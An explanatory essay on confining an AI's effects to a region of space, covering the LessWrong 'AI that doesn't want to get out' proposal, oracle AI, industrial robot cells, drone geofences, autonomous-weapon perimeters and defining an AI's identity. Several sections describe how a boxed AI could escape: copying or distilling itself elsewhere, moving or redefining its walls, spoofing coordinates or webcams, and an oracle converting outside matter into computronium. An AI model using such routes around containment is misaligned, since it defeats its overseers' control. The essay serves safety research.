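# Confining an AI's effects to a bounded region of space

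## The proposal to give an AI a fixed volume of space

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage, a spatial restriction is a proposed rule that an AI must keep itself, its actions, its aims or its effects within a stated region, such as a room or a building. The AI may do more or less as it likes inside the region but must change nothing outside it. The proposals concern hypothetical systems far more capable than people, for which ordinary supervision might not be enough. No machine can fully obey a rule against affecting anything outside the region, because a working computer gives off heat and pulls very slightly on everything around it through gravity.

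### How a harmless task could do harm

Much of the discussion assumes an AI with a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome o a number U(o). The AI takes the action that makes this number highest on average. This average, called the expected utility of an action a, is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability that o follows if the AI takes action a. U can reward anything, from cured patients to paperclips, and whatever it leaves out carries no weight in the choice.

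Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about making advanced AI do what people intend, uses the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice to illustrate side effects, which are changes an AI causes that are not part of its task. In the fable, a legion of self-replicating broomsticks keeps filling a cauldron that is already full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility function U is 1 if the cauldron is full at noon and 0 otherwise, and that each broomstick independently has a 5% chance of failing. One broomstick gives an expected utility of 0.95, two give 0.9975 and three give 0.999875. Each extra broomstick adds less than the one before, but always adds something. Flooding the floor does not lower U, which depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, so the best plan uses as many broomsticks as the magic can supply.

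A harmless task can also put an AI in competition with people for materials. Econlib (2016), an economics site, published a short version of this argument in a debate about AI risk. An AI whose only aim is to make paperclips would have no ill will toward people, but human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer. Such an AI would also have reason to improve itself, perfect its technology and gain control of resources, since each of these leads to more paperclips. This pattern, in which very different final aims favour the same intermediate steps, is usually called instrumental convergence. The writer who replied on Econlib granted that AIs would not be nice automatically, but found the companion claim, that intelligence can serve any compact goal, too full of jargon to accept or reject.

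One possible way to avoid these problems is to build an oracle AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superintelligent system that answers questions and cannot act in the world. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an informal argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that such a system would still have goals. False answers far outnumber true ones, so a system that reliably finds true ones must have some way of selecting them, and more computing power would improve the selection. An oracle might then conclude that it could answer better by turning all the matter outside its box into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), which would kill everything alive.

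This argument has a gap, because a program that merely calculates an output from an input can select true answers without planning to acquire better means of selecting them. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, whose paper on oracles includes some spatial rules, concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act. Since this is only probable, a further precaution could still be useful, and a boundary in space is a natural candidate.

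### Ten thousand cubic metres for one week

*AI that doesn't want to get out*, a LessWrong post, states the idea most clearly. It starts from a question-answering AI of this kind. Before switching it on, the builders fill its building with energy supplies, disks holding every fact people have learned in five thousand years, and raw material for computronium. The AI then has one week to invent a cure for AIDS. If it fails, the builders accept not having a cure.

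The AI's territory is ten thousand cubic metres, the volume of a cube about 21.5 metres on a side. It may do anything it wants there, apart from a few exclusions such as creating and torturing artificial people. It may not go outside for matter, energy or knowledge. It must keep things from coming in as far as it can, and it may let nothing out except waste heat. The heat has to leave uniformly, because an uneven flow could carry a message or amount to an explosion. The world should end up as it would have been if the AI had spent the week in another universe. This condition provides a baseline with which to compare the AI's effects.

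Several of the rules deal with the answer, the only thing meant to cross the boundary. The answer must be a printed book with no computer code in it. Builders willing to take more risk may instead accept a disk of text, audio, video or databases, so long as nothing on it is Turing-complete (able to run as a general-purpose program). The book lies in a chamber with breathable air, enough room for a person to enter and fetch it, and a button that starts another session. The chamber may hold nothing else, and the author specifically rules out bombs, nanites (microscopic robots) and a successor AI. When the week ends, the AI must shut down, with its energy use at zero.

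A separate rule requires the cure to destroy only HIV, without affecting any human cell, or anything else, beyond what the task absolutely requires. This rule has little to do with the ten thousand cubic metres, because a drug works in patients' bodies, far from the building and long after the week is over. For that part of the problem, the author relies on an ordinary rule against side effects. The region covers what the AI does while it works, so it offers no protection against a book with harmful contents.

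### Preventing and not wanting

The author introduces the plan as another attempt to put an AI in a box and tell it very sternly not to leave. These are two different safeguards. The box, whether it consists of walls or a missing network connection, prevents the AI from acting outside. But the AI may still want things there, and if it does, the box becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable. The instruction works on the AI's utility function. If the AI assigns low utility to every outcome in which it has affected the outside world, it has no reason to leave even when it can, and a more capable AI will follow the rule more thoroughly. The title shows which safeguard the author mainly had in mind, though the author claims only that it might help in combination with others.

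One commenter called the result an "agoraphobic AI" and recommended designing one as a practice problem, much easier than designing an AI that shares human values in general. The commenter compared it with a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder, because he does not now want anyone murdered. An AI with a settled aversion to the outside would likewise refuse any change to itself that would remove the aversion.

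The task in the post ends with a book in a room, so an AI that cared only about the task would have no aims for the rest of the world, but it could still have many uses for it, as the paperclip maker has for human atoms. The author therefore gives the AI an aversion to changing the outside world by adding the aim of leaving it as it would have been. Arbital's *Limited AGI* similarly distinguishes limiting an AI's powers from penalizing large effects, which, if it worked, would make the AI not want larger-scale plans in the first place. The article also warns that the tendency to seek more material and intellectual power appears in many places in an AI's reasoning. Designers would presumably have to counteract it in each one.

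Exact wording matters much more for the aversion than for the box. A prison's walls hold its prisoners even though their bodies exert a gravitational pull on the street outside, so the prison needs no rule about gravity. The aversion has no physical barrier to enforce it, so it depends on how the utility function is written. If the function ranks outcomes by whether anything outside has changed, it counts gravitational effects too, even if its author didn't mean to include them.

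### Why a region seemed easier to define than harm

Telling an AI to do no harm would be simpler than confining it to a fixed volume of space, but nobody knows how to specify what harm is. *The Friendly AI Game*, another LessWrong thread, turns this difficulty into a game in which players propose utility functions and other players explain why a superhuman AI built with them would do something hideous. The thread's author hoped the game would be fun and would persuade people that the problem is hard, and saw a small chance that someone would find a better proposal than any so far.

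Arbital explains more carefully why harm is hard to define. Suppose a long list of variables V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on describes the world. Doing harm means changing some of these variables for the worse. Which variables matter, and which changes are for the worse, depends on human values, which are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. A list of forbidden changes also protects only against dangers that its writers foresaw, and an AI that gains new abilities can start to affect things that are not on the list.

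The alternative is a low-impact AI, one designed to do its task while changing as little else in the world as possible, whether or not the changes would matter. The hope is that "few side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. According to Arbital, though, nobody yet knows how to state that core compactly.

A fixed region seems to go further towards the same hope of avoiding questions of value. A few coordinates define its boundary without referring to anyone's welfare, and the rule covers everything outside, including things that nobody thought to list. However, two details of the post suggest that the proposal doesn't avoid those questions completely. The exception for tortured artificial people is a moral judgement, and the author needed it inside the region, where the AI was supposed to be free to do anything. And when a commenter pointed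 out that people would try to break in, the reply was that they would have themselves to blame when the AI turned their remains into nanomachines. The rules do allow this, since an intruder's body is inside the ten thousand cubic metres. A designer who wanted the intruder to survive would have to add a rule about harm.

Other commenters doubted that such a confined machine would be very useful. One thought it safe but unlikely to cure AIDS, and argued that the real need was for an AI that could safely improve itself very rapidly, because otherwise somebody else's AI would do it first. Someone replied that there might be a few weeks before a rival appeared, perhaps long enough to ask the confined AI how to build a properly friendly one. That makes the book more valuable, but also more dangerous if the confined AI has bad intentions.

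### The objection from physics

The most serious criticism in the thread was that the rule makes no physical sense. One commenter said that the idea of affecting this but not that exists only in a “fuzzy human folk ontology”. An ontology here is the set of basic kinds of thing that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. A machine in a locked building physically affects the street outside, although people would not ordinarily say so, and the rule therefore amounts to telling the AI not to exist. Arbital makes the same point about low impact in general, noting that even the twitch of a thumb eventually exerts infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy.

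The reply in the thread conceded that physics prevents the AI from really cutting itself off from the universe, but added that “it shouldn’t enjoy this fact.” This is a considerable retreat, and probably a wise one, from prohibiting all influence to preferring less of it. The same idea underlies an impact penalty, which subtracts from an AI’s score in proportion to how much it changes the world. But such a preference requires a way to measure influence, which the reply did not offer.

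A second objection concerned the exceptions. The rule has to permit gravity, since every object with mass attracts every other, and it has to permit some radiation. The commenter argued that setting off a nuclear warhead could then pass as emitting waste heat and radiation. The reply was that the post had already dealt with explosions. It had partly done so by requiring uniform heat, but it had set no limit on the amount. The energy of a one-megaton bomb, released evenly over a week, comes to about 7 gigawatts, or roughly the heat of two large nuclear reactors. A single building could emit that much heat steadily and still satisfy the rule.

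The reply saw no danger in gravity but allowed that an AI might do something with vibration. The author’s appendix takes up both. Vibration is a form of energy that the AI cannot possibly keep in, the author writes, and so perhaps are the shifts in gravity as objects move about inside. The author considered adding a rule for each and decided to state the general goal instead. It has three parts:

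- Energy may escape, but in whatever form has the least effect on people. If people would ignore one form, while another would kill, harm, alarm or inform them, the AI must choose the one they would ignore.
- The AI must keep out energy from outside or, failing that, minimise the information it carries. The author was not sure that this part was necessary.
- Information flow across the boundary must stay low, above all from the AI to people, and anything the AI wants to say or do has to go through the answer.

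The appendix is a better proposal than the original. It deals with the slow bomb, which would hardly count as the form of energy with the least effect on people. It also fixes a problem with the comparison to another universe, which taken strictly would have ruled out the book as well. But it does so by changing the standard. The original test was whether anything crossed a surface. The new test is partly whether what crosses would hurt or alarm anybody, which is close to the question about harm that the region was meant to avoid. It is also whether what crosses carries information, which may be a separate question, since a flash of radiation could kill without conveying any information and a faint, harmless vibration could carry a message.

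No object with mass can obey the literal rule, and the looser one relies on notions of effect and information that the post doesn't define. It is unclear whether any reading of the rule is one an AI could obey and would still protect the people outside.

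## What can be kept inside a region: the machine, its actions, its aims or its effects

Some of the rules in the LessWrong post limit where the AI acts, and others limit its effects. A machine can obey one kind of rule and break the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Four readings of "stay inside"

Call the region R. An instruction to stay inside R can mean at least four things:

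- The machine's body stays inside. Every part of it is in R at all times.
- The machine acts only on things inside. Whatever it grips, cuts, heats or sends commands to is in R.
- The machine's aim concerns only what is inside. For an AI with a utility function U, this means that U(o₁) = U(o₂) whenever the outcomes o₁ and o₂ are the same inside R, however much they differ outside.
- The machine changes nothing outside. Everything beyond R goes as it would have gone under the baseline, for instance if the machine had stayed switched off.

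The second reading relies on the difference between acting on a thing and affecting it. A robot that drops a bottle acts on the bottle and affects the person who later steps on the broken glass. People usually say a machine acts only on the first thing it touches or commands, though this is partly convention.

An AI's machine, actions, aims and effects can each be confined to a region while the other three are not. For example, a share-trading program can run on a server in a locked room while it places orders on an exchange in another country, tries to increase a balance in a distant bank, and changes the prices other people pay.

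Suppose the region is the site of a dam, and a computer in a distant city opens and closes the dam's gates to prevent flooding in a town downstream. The computer acts only on things at the site. But the computer itself is in the city, its aim concerns the town, and it changes the level of the river for many kilometres.

An AI could also have an aim confined to a region while its location, actions and effects are not. Suppose an AI in a data centre abroad is scored only on whether a museum vault stays at 18 °C for the next century. It might take over a power station to secure the vault's electricity, because its aim gives it no reason to avoid harm outside the vault.

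A machine that satisfies only the rule about effects is harder to find, because a machine that works outside the region normally changes something there. The exception is when something else would have produced the same result. For example, a robot with the job of keeping a street lit might stand on a pavement outside the region and press the lamp switch at the exact moment when a timer would have turned the lamp on anyway. Its body, action and aim are all outside the region, but the street is as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, apart from the robot's heat and the wear on the switch.

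The LessWrong post relies on an aversion that is itself an aim about the outside, so its proposal gives up confining the AI's aims to the region in order to confine its effects.

Engineers already restrict machines to regions, and governments are discussing further restrictions. These machines are much less capable than the ones in the AI safety proposals, but the restrictions give some idea of which kinds of confinement people can enforce.

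### Fences around factory robots

An industrial robot is typically a jointed arm strong enough to injure anyone it hits. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for such robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool on the arm, the task program and the workpiece. An application with safeguards that protect people is called a robot cell.

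Engineers distinguish four spaces in and around a robot arm's reach. The maximum space is everything that the arm, its tool and the part it holds could sweep through. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space left after limiting devices, such as metal stops or safety-rated software, prevent some movements. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot's program uses. Fences, light curtains (rows of light beams) and other safeguards enclose the safeguarded space, which must contain the restricted space.

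Suppose a robot arm reaches 2 metres and its tool and workpiece add 0.7 metres. If it can turn all the way round, it sweeps a circle of about 23 square metres. If stops limit it to half a turn, it sweeps about 11 square metres, and the fence only needs to surround that half, plus a margin.

Part 2 of ISO (2025) has separate clauses on establishing restricted spaces, limiting motion, perimeter safeguarding and protective stops. They cover two kinds of breach. If the arm reaches the edge of its restricted space, a metal stop blocks it or a controller that reads the joint positions halts it. If a person opens the gate or breaks a light beam, a sensor triggers a protective stop. Much of the perimeter safeguarding is therefore meant to detect people coming in rather than the robot getting out.

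The light beam must be far enough from the arm that the arm can stop before the person reaches it. Safety engineers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so if the arm takes half a second to stop, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for a person's reach.

The rules confine the robot's body and most of what it acts on, since the maximum space includes the tool and workpiece. They don't try to stop everything at the fence. ISO devotes an annex to the points where material enters and leaves, because a cell has to let material out to be useful. Separate clauses cover temperature and fire, hazardous substances, and lasers. Vibration, also a concern in the LessWrong post, is among the topics for the instruction handbook.

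Part 1 leaves some outside effects to other rules. ISO (2025) excludes noise from its scope because noise is not generally a significant hazard of the robot alone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* treats welding, laser cutting and machining as applications that bring additional hazards. A fence correctly placed for a moving arm may not block the light from a welding torch.

A fence can't protect people who share a space with a robot, and Part 2 covers other methods. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as a person comes near. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on how hard it presses or strikes. This second method bounds one narrow effect, the force on a human body, which an instrument can measure. Small robots also get some allowances. ELE Times gives the thresholds as less than 10 kilograms, 250 millimetres per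 second and 50 newtons, none of which depends on where the robot is.

### No-fly zones for drones

Geofencing uses satellite positioning to keep a vehicle inside or outside an area on a map. A drone with a geofence compares its position with a stored map of forbidden zones, and its software can stop it from taking off inside a zone or flying into one.

This rule limits only where the drone itself can go. Its camera can see across the line and people on the far side can hear its motors, but neither counts as a breach. The drone also checks its own position, so it could cross the line without anyone noticing if its map is outdated or its position reading is wrong.

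DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used to enforce such zones in the United States. On 13 January 2025, it began replacing its own zone data there with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). It also turned its Restricted Zones, or No-Fly Zones, into Enhanced Warning Zones at the same time. It had made similar changes in the European Union the year before. DJI's app still warns pilots about places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, but no longer stops them from flying there, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

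The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) describes DJI's old zones as GPS-controlled fences that automatically disabled drones near forbidden areas, and the new system as a warning that the pilot can bypass. DJI's reply to critics, *Get The Facts*, says the system was always for education and not for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with fences that disabled drones. The Droning Company's article also mentions a collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft around the time of the change. One collision is weak evidence about either policy, but it shows the kind of accident that could happen if pilots ignore a warning.

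DJI argued that the change gave control back to operators, in line with the FAA's emphasis on their responsibility. The argument has some merit, because being near a power plant is only a rough sign of doing harm there, and a fence based only on position also stops an inspector the plant has hired. The law still restricts the airspace, but someone now has to catch violators because the drone no longer stops them. DJI connected its update with Remote ID, a US requirement that most drones broadcast their identity and position by radio, which makes violators easier to catch.

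### Area, time and scale limits for autonomous weapons

Spatial limits on autonomous weapons are still mostly proposals. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

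The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended binding rules for these weapons in May 2021. It wanted states to prohibit any that target human beings and any whose effects people could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the types of target and situations of use. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. A position paper by the ICRC (2026) repeats the limits on duration, area and scale.

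Such limits would partly preserve existing practice. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) points out that weapons with some autonomy have existed for years, but have operated for limited periods in limited areas and environments.

How long a weapon operates matters as much as the area it is given. A weapon that flies at 100 kilometres per hour can reach anything within about 17 kilometres in ten minutes, and anything within 500 kilometres in five hours, an area 900 times as large. The operator's knowledge of the area also goes out of date. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Ireland told other governments in a 2026 session, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the operator's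 assessment of targets becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it operates in.

Ireland was speaking in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. A group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained two spatial limits. One clause listed geographical scope, duration, types of target and number of engagements among the restrictions that would help users anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The other called on states to limit a weapon's operation to a "defined perimeter" and its use to military objects.

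The word "operation" could refer to the weapon's body or to its actions. A gun just inside the perimeter can hit a house well beyond it, and if the perimeter restricts only the gun's position, that shot doesn't violate the limit.

The draft also included no method for detecting that a weapon had left its perimeter. It did provide for ways to stop a weapon, through timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, and for investigations after incidents that might have broken the law.

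A separate clause prohibited the use of LAWS if their effects in attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. Under that law's principle of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so some harm is lawful, whether inside or outside the perimeter.

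Another clause came close to restricting the weapon's aims by requiring that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' final day, Turkey said it understood a similar clause in the 2026 text to let a weapon act autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised. Such a clause keeps the weapon's task fixed, but the task could still concern a target anywhere.

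The text became weaker during 2026. The December version included a restriction to military objectives in the same clause as the perimeter, but that restriction was gone by August. The ICRC asked for it back in a stricter form that would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its proposed additions did not mention a perimeter.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described it as a non-binding text that could lead to treaty negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text kept the requirement for human control and judgement but lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including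 Russia and the United States, for weakening it. Losing these references matters more for confining a weapon's effects than for confining its area of operation, since a commander can keep an unpredictable weapon inside a valley without being able to anticipate what it will do there.

Governments then disagreed over what to do with the report. At a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop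 international 'killer robots' pact*, the parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

So the convention still has no binding rule that specifically confines autonomous weapons to an area. Armed forces can impose such limits on themselves, and the general law of armed conflict may require them in a particular attack.

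### A faulty part from a fenced cell

Suppose a robot in a fenced cell in Germany welds brackets for car seats. A worn tool leaves a few welds weak. The factory ships the brackets to Brazil, where one breaks in a crash two years later.

The robot's body never left the cell, and it acted on brackets only while they were in the cell, so it passes the first two tests. If its software had also ordered steel from a supplier in another town, it would have failed the test for actions, even though its body was bolted to the factory floor.

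An ordinary welding robot follows a program and hardly has an aim. But suppose a more capable controller learns from a score that counts the welds that pass a camera check inside the cell. Its aim then concerns only the inside of the cell, so a weld that looks right to the camera but later breaks in a customer's car scores as well as a sound one. If the score depended instead on how many brackets broke in customers' cars, the aim would extend far beyond the cell, and the controller would have a reason to weld properly.

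On the last reading, the robot has broken the rule, because somebody in Brazil is hurt who would otherwise have been safe. But it would have broken the rule even with perfect welds, since a car with a sound seat is also a change in Brazil. Taken literally, the rule would stop the factory from selling anything. An exception for the finished product, like the LessWrong post's exception for the book, would let out the weak brackets along with the good ones. If the cell makes 400,000 brackets a year and one in 20,000 is weak, 20 weak brackets leave each year through the opening for finished parts, and no light curtain or joint sensor detects a fault.

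Manufacturers deal with weak brackets through measures such as inspections, serial numbers and recalls, none of which depends on where the fence is. The rules for drones and the proposals for weapons take much the same approach. In all these fields, the boundary applies to bodies and actions, which are fairly easy to locate, and nobody tries to keep every effect inside it. Separate limits cover particular kinds of effect, such as the force of a robot's touch or the expected harm to civilians.

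This arrangement depends on people knowing roughly which effects to worry about. Even for factory robots, ISO acknowledges in its introduction to Part 2 that applications vary too much to list every significant hazard, and the standard's technical requirements begin with risk assessment. An engineer can assess a welding cell because the ways welding hurts people are familiar. An AI that invents its own methods would be much harder to assess, and a rule covering everything outside the boundary would be far more valuable for it, if anyone could state one that it could obey.

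## Saying where the region is and what counts as the AI

The rule has to define both the region and the AI that must stay in it before anyone can ask what leaks out. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the paper on oracles mentioned earlier, discusses both definitions under spatial restrictions. It treats "stay in the box" as something to write into the AI's motivation, so the AI itself has to understand what the words refer to.

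A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls defining space and time the biggest challenge in writing rules for an oracle. If the AI understood space and time correctly, many other restrictions would be easy to add. To program that understanding directly, the builders would have to specify an ontology that includes the AI's own existence, its location and the consequences of its actions, and the AI would have to interpret that ontology as they do.

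### Copies, near-copies and teams

Nobody needs to define the robot in a welding cell, because it is a single object bolted to the floor. An AI is a program, and a program can run in two places at once. If the rule covers only the computer in the building, the AI can obey it and still send its code to a computer elsewhere. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore suggests that the definition should cover the machine itself and also:

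- any copy of its code
- any copy with slight modifications
- any code with functionally similar behaviour
- any assemblage of subprograms that together behave as the AI would.

The list ends with "and so on", and each item still needs a rigorous definition.

Exact copies of a model are easy to recognise because their files match. Slightly modified copies are harder to recognise, but researchers have made progress. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two neural networks started from separate random settings or one derives from the other. Reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. So if two networks developed separately, unit 57 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 57 in the other. The test measures how similar the two networks are, shuffles the units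 of one many times, and checks whether the original order matches better than the shuffled ones. It identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including one in which a model had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (fragments of text).

Shuffling a stolen network's units defeats this test. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that realigns the units first. It worked reliably in their experiments, but it doesn't give exact error probabilities.

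Neither test covers code that merely behaves like the AI. In distillation, a developer trains a new network on the outputs of an old one, and Zhu and colleagues count the new network as independent because its starting settings were independent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares behaviour instead. The method gives two models a range of random prompts and looks for unusually close agreement. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the method compares the rate of agreement with the rate among models known to be unrelated.

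An oracle is even harder to identify by its behaviour, because its job is to give true answers and any other good oracle would give mostly the same ones. If the test of behaviour were loose, a rival laboratory's oracle would count as part of this AI, which would then be outside the box before anyone had switched it on. A strict test would miss a distilled copy that deliberately answered a few questions differently.

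Legislators have also had to define what counts as a given AI model. SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered "derivatives" of a model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these included unmodified copies, copies modified after training, fine-tuned copies (ones given further training) and copies combined with other software. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if its further training stayed within a limit, initially 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations.

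New York's RAISE Act at first went further and covered some models that copy a larger model's behaviour. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that it included smaller models distilled from a large one, with "similar or equivalent capabilities", if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped distillation from the definition. A law on the duties of large companies can perhaps ignore cheap copies, but a spatial rule has to count them, because a copy running outside the region breaks the confinement however little it cost to make.

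The last item on the list, a team of programs that together behave as the AI would, may be the hardest to identify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to speed up a home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and works with a group of small, cheap ones that later cease to exist. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. The article's working definition of an agent is an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals. But the goals have to be inferred from behaviour, and two programs can behave alike while pursuing different ones. The article also notes that a single conversation with a language model may run on chips in several data centres on different continents. The builders of a sealed oracle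 could avoid that by putting all its hardware in one building, but they would still need to recognise a team assembled elsewhere.

A rule that works through motivation also depends on what the AI regards as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with models that identified with different things, such as their weights (the numbers set during training), a goal or a single running instance. Each model tended to protect whatever it identified with. An AI that identified with its weights would count sending a copy of them abroad as leaving the building, but one that identified with a single running instance would not.

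### Walls that the AI can move

Armstrong and colleagues consider specifying the box either by physical objects or by coordinates. Suppose the rule is that the AI must stay in the room enclosed by four particular walls. If the AI can move the walls, it can enlarge the room by pushing them outwards and still obey the rule. If it can replace them, it can build four new walls around the city and argue that these are now the walls the rule refers to. The builders therefore have to prevent the AI from changing what the specification refers to, either by moving the objects or by reinterpreting the words.

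Even a wall that doesn't move has to be identified. For a lead-lined box, the AI needs to know what lead is, and Armstrong and colleagues object that lead atoms are not fundamental. The most basic level of a physical theory may contain nothing called lead, so somebody has to specify which physical process counts as lead. Defining a lead atom as one with 82 protons in its nucleus leaves protons to be defined, and they are made of quarks. The definition of lead also doesn't settle how many atoms a wall can lose before it stops being a wall. Losing one atom makes no difference and losing a doorway's worth does, but the cases in between are unclear.

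People manage well with vague words like "wall" because they know roughly what a wall is for. The definition matters only for an AI that doesn't share this understanding and might follow the words while ignoring their purpose.

### Coordinates that leave the building behind

Coordinates seem to avoid these problems, since the AI can't push a set of numbers outwards. But they have to be measured from something, and the choice matters a great deal for a small region. Suppose the builders take the ten-thousand-cubic-metre region from *AI that doesn't want to get out*, make it a cube about 21.5 metres on a side, and fix it in coordinates centred on the Sun, with axes that keep pointing at the same distant stars. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 29,800 metres per second. If it is moving parallel to one side of the cube, it carries the machine completely out in about 0.72 milliseconds (21.5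 ÷ 29,800 seconds), so the machine breaks the rule even if it stays still on the ground.

| Coordinates fixed to | Speed of the building | Time to move 21.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| The ground nearby | almost zero | no limit in practice |
| The Earth's centre, without turning with the Earth | up to 465 metres per second | 46 milliseconds at the equator |
| The Sun | about 29.8 kilometres per second | 0.72 milliseconds |
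| The centre of the galaxy | roughly 230 kilometres per second | about 0.09 milliseconds |

The region can be defined in coordinates that move with the ground, like those on a map. This works well for a week in a building, with a small margin for tides in the solid ground. But these coordinates depend on physical objects, such as a survey mark or a set of navigation satellites. An AI that could shift the mark or fake the satellites' signals could move the region without touching its boundary.

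If the coordinates are tied to distant bodies, the AI can't reach the bodies, but it can still interfere with observations of them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people have no direct access to the Sun, only to light and other physical processes that they believe come from it, so a rule that mentions the Sun has to specify which processes count. If the rule defines the Sun as "whatever this camera shows as the Sun", an AI that controls the camera can put a lamp in front of it. In a parallel case from Arbital's *Ontology identification*, an AI that wants its webcam to show pictures of diamonds can get them by seizing control of the webcam, without making a diamond.

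### When the AI's physics changes

Even if the builders define the walls and the coordinates in terms of the AI's current model of the world, the AI may later replace that model. A goal that the AI could evaluate in the old model may then have no clear meaning in the new one, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an AI whose model uses only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When the AI adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and its utility function would then lack the inputs it was defined on.

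Relativity could do the same to a rule about place. Imagine an AI that believes in Newton's absolute space, where a location stays the same location whatever the Earth, the Sun and everything else are doing. Its builders could give it either of two rules, which seem equivalent:

- No part of the machine may be at a point of absolute space outside R.
- Every part of the machine must be at a point of absolute space inside R.

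Then the AI learns relativity, which has no absolute space. Since the points that both rules refer to don't exist, the AI can't break the first rule wherever it goes, and it can't obey the second. The builders would find out which wording they had chosen only when the AI ignored the boundary or concluded that it was already in violation.

Sizes and durations also depend on who measures them. If a machine and its building travel past the machine's builders at 99.5% of the speed of light, about ten weeks pass on the builders' clocks during one week on the machine's. The building could contain 100,000 cubic metres when measured from inside but only about 10,000 when measured by the builders. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an AI free to redefine its own chronology would be a security risk, since so many human definitions involve time.

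The builders could prevent this trick by specifying clocks and rulers at rest in the building. An ordinary building's measurements would also barely change, since even at the Earth's orbital speed a 21.5-metre wall shrinks by only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The worry is more about undiscovered physics, because the builders can't write exceptions for it in advance. *Ontology identification* notes that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

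Forbidding the AI to change its basic model doesn't solve the problem. *Ontology identification* describes a machine with unlimited computing power that wants to make diamonds and can conceive only of universes built from basic, classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that a gigantic computer made of such atoms was simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then care about diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer rather than diamonds in ours. A rule about walls of basic lead atoms could go wrong in the same way, with the AI respecting a wall in the imaginary universe and ignoring the real one.

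de Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Call the old model O₀, with utility function U₀, and the new model O₁. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to each state t of the old one. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s) × U₀(t).

To find φ, he also sets up a map in the other direction and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. A program translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in reverse, and it also compares what the AI would expect to sense under each model. The program tries to minimize the total mismatch, which is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a measure of how badly one probability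 distribution approximates another.

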